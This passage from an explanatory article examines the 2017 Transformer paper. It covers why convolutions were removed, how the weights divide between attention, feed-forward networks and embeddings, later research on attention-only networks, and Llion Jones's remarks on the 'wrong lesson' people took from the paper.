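The translation also mixes up speakers in places. It attributes a description of a laboratory in Palo Alto with robots and biologists to Gomez, who runs a language-model company. The laboratory must belong to Uszkoreit's company, which designs RNA molecules. The remark attributed to Vaswani could in principle be someone else's too. The account of the ablations is more certainly Jones's, because NVIDIA quotes him independently.

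There is a plausible technical reason the convolutions became unnecessary. In a November 2023 lecture for Stanford's CS25, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Transformer*, Vaswani compared convolution with attention using a sentence about a cat licking its owner's hand. To represent who did what to whom, the vector for "licked" must include information about both the cat and the owner. A single attention head can give each of them half the weight, but the resulting average blurs them together.

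A convolution avoids this problem by multiplying the vector at each neighbouring position by a different matrix, so it can take one kind of information from "cat" and another from "owner". The Transformer can do much the same with several attention heads, because one head can put all its weight on "cat" and another on "owner". Vaswani added that some heads in the trained model looked like convolutions, collecting information from nearby words.

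If the heads could learn to do what a convolution does, a separate convolution would have added little, while still using computing time and giving the model more weights to train. Vaswani did not give this as the reason for removing convolutions, however, and the improvement could have had another cause, such as a change in the training settings made at around the same time.

The model kept convolutions only in a narrow sense. Vaswani and colleagues mention that its feed-forward layers can also be described as "two convolutions with kernel size 1". But a convolution of size 1 covers only one word, so it cannot carry information between words, which is what the team had used convolutions for.

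### How much of the model is attention?

Attention accounts for less than a third of the base model's weights, calculated from the layer sizes that Vaswani and colleagues give.

Each attention block has four matrices of 512 by 512 numbers. Three of them produce the queries, keys and values for all eight heads, and the fourth combines the heads' outputs. That makes about 1.05 million weights per block. The model has 18 such blocks, one in each of the six encoder layers and two in each of the six decoder layers.

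Each of the 12 layers also has a feed-forward network with two matrices, which together have about 2.1 million weights. The first expands a token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second shrinks it back. The model also stores an embedding, a learned vector of 512 numbers, for each of the roughly 37,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It uses the same embeddings to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

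The big model has vectors twice as long and feed-forward networks twice as wide, so the same method gives:

| Part | Base model | Share | Big model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 18.9 million | 30% | 75.5 million | 35% |
| Feed-forward networks | 25.2 million | 40% | 100.7 million | 47% |
| Embeddings | 18.9 million | 30% | 37.9 million | 18% |
| Total | 63.0 million | | 214.0 million | |

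The totals differ slightly from the 65 million and 213 million the team reports, and the vocabulary size is only approximate. The figures for attention and the feed-forward networks are more certain because they match the reported sizes of the team's variants. For example, doubling the width of the feed-forward networks should add 25.2 million weights, and the reported size rises from 65 million to 90 million. Shortening the keys from 64 numbers to 16 should remove 7.1 million, and the reported size falls to 58 million.

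Six of the 18 attention blocks connect the decoder to the encoder, as attention already did in the recurrent systems of the time. The other 12 use self-attention, which was the new part, and together they have only about 12.6 million weights, about a fifth of the base model.

The number of weights is a poor measure of importance, though. Attention's distinctive steps are comparing queries with keys, applying softmax and averaging the values, and none of these has weights of its own. The embeddings should perhaps not count against the title either, since the competing translation systems needed them too. If they are excluded, attention has three sevenths of the weights in both models.

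The feed-forward networks are harder to dismiss because each one replaces negative numbers with zero between its two matrices, which lets the model compute things that no weighted average of its inputs could produce. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Vaswani raised the possibility that attention is "just routing information" so that the much larger feed-forward layers can learn the important features. In the same passage, he also called attention the model's "primary workhorse".

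### Attention without the other layers

The 2017 paper never tests attention alone. All of its variants also keep feed-forward networks, residual connections and layer normalization. A residual connection, or skip connection, adds a layer's input to its output to preserve the original information. Layer normalization rescales each word's vector to keep the numbers in a steady range.

Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas proved in *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2021) that in a deep stack of self-attention layers with no skip connections or feed-forward networks, the vectors for all the words converge on a single vector, so the network can't tell the words apart.

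Every layer replaces each vector with an average, so some convergence is expected. It happens so fast because the averages also become more alike. As the words' vectors get closer together, their queries and keys do too, so each word spreads its attention in nearly the same way. In Dong and colleagues' bound, the remaining difference between the words is roughly cubed at every layer, provided that the initial difference and the weights are small enough. Ignoring the constants, a difference of 0.1 would become 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two.

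Skip connections largely prevent this collapse, because they keep adding back the vectors from before the averaging. Feed-forward networks slow it by pushing similar vectors apart.

However, Bobby He, James Martens, Guodong Zhang and colleagues (2023) later trained deep Transformers with neither skip connections nor normalization. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, they changed the attention layers so that each word at first attends mostly to itself, and the resulting models matched standard ones after about five times as many training steps. Xinyi Wu, Amir Ajorlou, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that layer normalization can also prevent a complete collapse, whereas Dong and colleagues had found that it did not.

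In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, Edouard Grave, Guillaume Lample and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks with extra keys and values in each attention layer, which stay the same for every text. Their language models performed as well as those with feed-forward networks. This design is closer to the literal meaning of Jones's title than the 2017 model is, but the extra keys and values do much the same job as the networks they replaced, and the design still has skip connections.

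Taken literally, the title is false for the 2017 Transformer. Less than half of the model's weights are used for attention, and a deep stack of ordinary attention layers alone would lose the differences between words.

### What attention replaced

The title is accurate in a narrower sense, as a description of how information moves from one position in a text to another. Recurrent networks pass it along in a running summary, and convolutional networks collect it from neighbouring positions. In the Transformer, only attention moves it, while the feed-forward networks, skip connections and normalization handle each word's vector separately.

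Without its attention blocks, the encoder would process every word separately. The decoder would also lose access to the source sentence and could predict each new word only from the one before it. Attention still needs the added position values to detect word order.

This narrower reading also fits the paper's text. The abstract describes the network as "based solely on attention mechanisms", which is about as strong as the title, but immediately adds that it dispenses with recurrence and convolutions. The conclusion says more specifically that self-attention replaces the recurrent layers of earlier encoder–decoder models. Vaswani and colleagues also describe the feed-forward networks, skip connections and normalization, so anyone who read past the first page would know that the model had other parts.

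On stage at NVIDIA's event, Vaswani followed his remark about convolutions by mentioning multi-head attention and many other things he considered very important, according to BlockTempo. He didn't dispute the title, but he evidently didn't think it covered every important part of the model.

### The "wrong lesson"

In his "Transformer Anecdotes" talk, very probably the 15-minute one that AI Week scheduled for May 2026, Jones said he feared that "people have taken the wrong lesson away from this paper" and wanted to correct the misconception. Antoine Buteau quotes the remark but not Jones's explanation of which lesson he meant.

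One candidate is the belief that the Transformer succeeded because attention is a better idea than what came before. Jones had argued against this four months earlier in Munich, on a panel that DLD lists as "Closing the Intelligence Gap". Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), a summary of the panel, quotes him as saying that the Transformer "was actually an engineering breakthrough" and not an architectural one. He pointed out that its components, including attention and residual connections, already existed. He thought the main change was that the network could process all the words at once, and that recurrent networks would work just as well if researchers could scale them up as effectively.

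Jones told the Munich audience that reading a thousand words at a time meant a thousandfold increase in speed. That overstates the practical gain in 2017. A Transformer does need a thousand times fewer sequential steps to read a thousand words, but engineers already kept their chips busy by training recurrent networks on many sentences at once. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that the base model needed only about a seventh of the computing that Google's recurrent system did for English to German. It also translated better.

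His other remarks in the May talk are consistent with this reading. He said that the team had designed the Transformer for the hardware of the time, and that "now, of course, the hardware is designed for the transformer" (quoted by Buteau).

Another candidate is the belief that attention is all AI will ever need. Jones said in the same talk that "we have to move on and do something new", and he has told another interviewer that he doesn't think the Transformer is the final architecture. The two readings are compatible. If the Transformer succeeded largely because it suited the chips of 2017, its success is weak evidence that no better design exists, and chips now built around it make it harder for a different design to compete.
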